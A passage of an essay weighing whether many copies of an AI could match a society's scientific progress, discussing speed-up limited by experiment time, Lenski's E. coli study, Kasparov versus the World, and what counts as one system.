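All of these agents began with human knowledge, and the models are now old. The experiments lasted hours or days. They are reasonable evidence that groups of copies can divide labour and reuse results, but very weak evidence about what a large population would do over centuries.

Even among people, greater numbers don't automatically help. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed each move online with advice from four strong young players and then voted. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply to Chollet, takes this to mean that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is so slow. It's a fair point, though voting on moves is an especially bad way to combine brains, and Kasparov later admitted that he had been reading the team's discussion.

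### Waiting for experiments

Some things take time however many copies are thinking. If a fraction w of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{w+(1-w)/k}$$

Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast. That implies that waiting for computers took up about 2 per cent of their working time before the speed-up, which seems low for a field where a large training run can take months. If waiting took up 10 per cent, they would make progress just under 10 times as fast, and if it took up half, about twice as fast.

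Some biological experiments can only go as fast as the organisms reproduce, and more thinking doesn't speed that up. In 1988 Richard Lenski put samples of one strain of *E. coli* into twelve flasks and let them divide. After about 15 years and more than 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally can't do. A thousand flasks might have produced the change sooner. But when his team restarted the experiment from frozen samples, the results suggested that the change depended on earlier mutations, so even a lucky flask would have needed many generations.

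The fraction isn't fixed, however. A system that thinks more can choose better experiments, or find a way to do without them. For instance, predicting a protein's structure with a neural network can replace months or years of laboratory work. In its reply, MIRI argues more broadly that intelligent agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find them.

Only part of human history was spent waiting for results. In the early 1600s Galileo rolled balls down a sloping groove and timed them by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel. The ancient Greeks had everything this required, but for two thousand years no one both thought of the experiment and took its result seriously. More thinking could have shortened that delay, though it couldn't have made Lenski's bacteria evolve faster.

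### When copies stop being one system

A thousand identical copies of an AI are easy to count as one system. But to replace a society, the copies would probably have to become different from one another, with different experiences trained into their weights and different theories to defend. After a few years they might be no more alike than people are, and we don't count people as one system even though they share a common design and nearly all their DNA.

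Yudkowsky doesn't think the word "individual" matters, because he thinks a hundred agents that act coherently have the same practical effect as one. This view makes sense for judging how powerful a system is, but it fits science less well, because a healthy scientific community isn't very coherent, and its members spend their careers on theories that can't all be true.

A more useful way to define one system is by where its knowledge comes from. A population of copies counts as one system if every copy descends from the same starting network and learns only from other copies and from the world, however much the copies disagree. On that reading, premise 3 is plausible. No known feature of societies is permanently out of reach for such a population, but nobody has shown that it would develop enough variety to keep discovering things, and it would sometimes have to wait for events in the world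 to unfold, as we do.

The stricter reading, with only one copy running, is much harder to satisfy. A copy that worked 50 times as fast as a person for 30 years would have the working time of a scholar who lived for 1,500 years and had nobody to disagree with. It might do better than such a scholar, because engineers could make it much larger than a brain and have it pursue many lines of thought at once. If it still failed, that would not be evidence of magic sauce, because no human being has developed a civilization's knowledge alone either.
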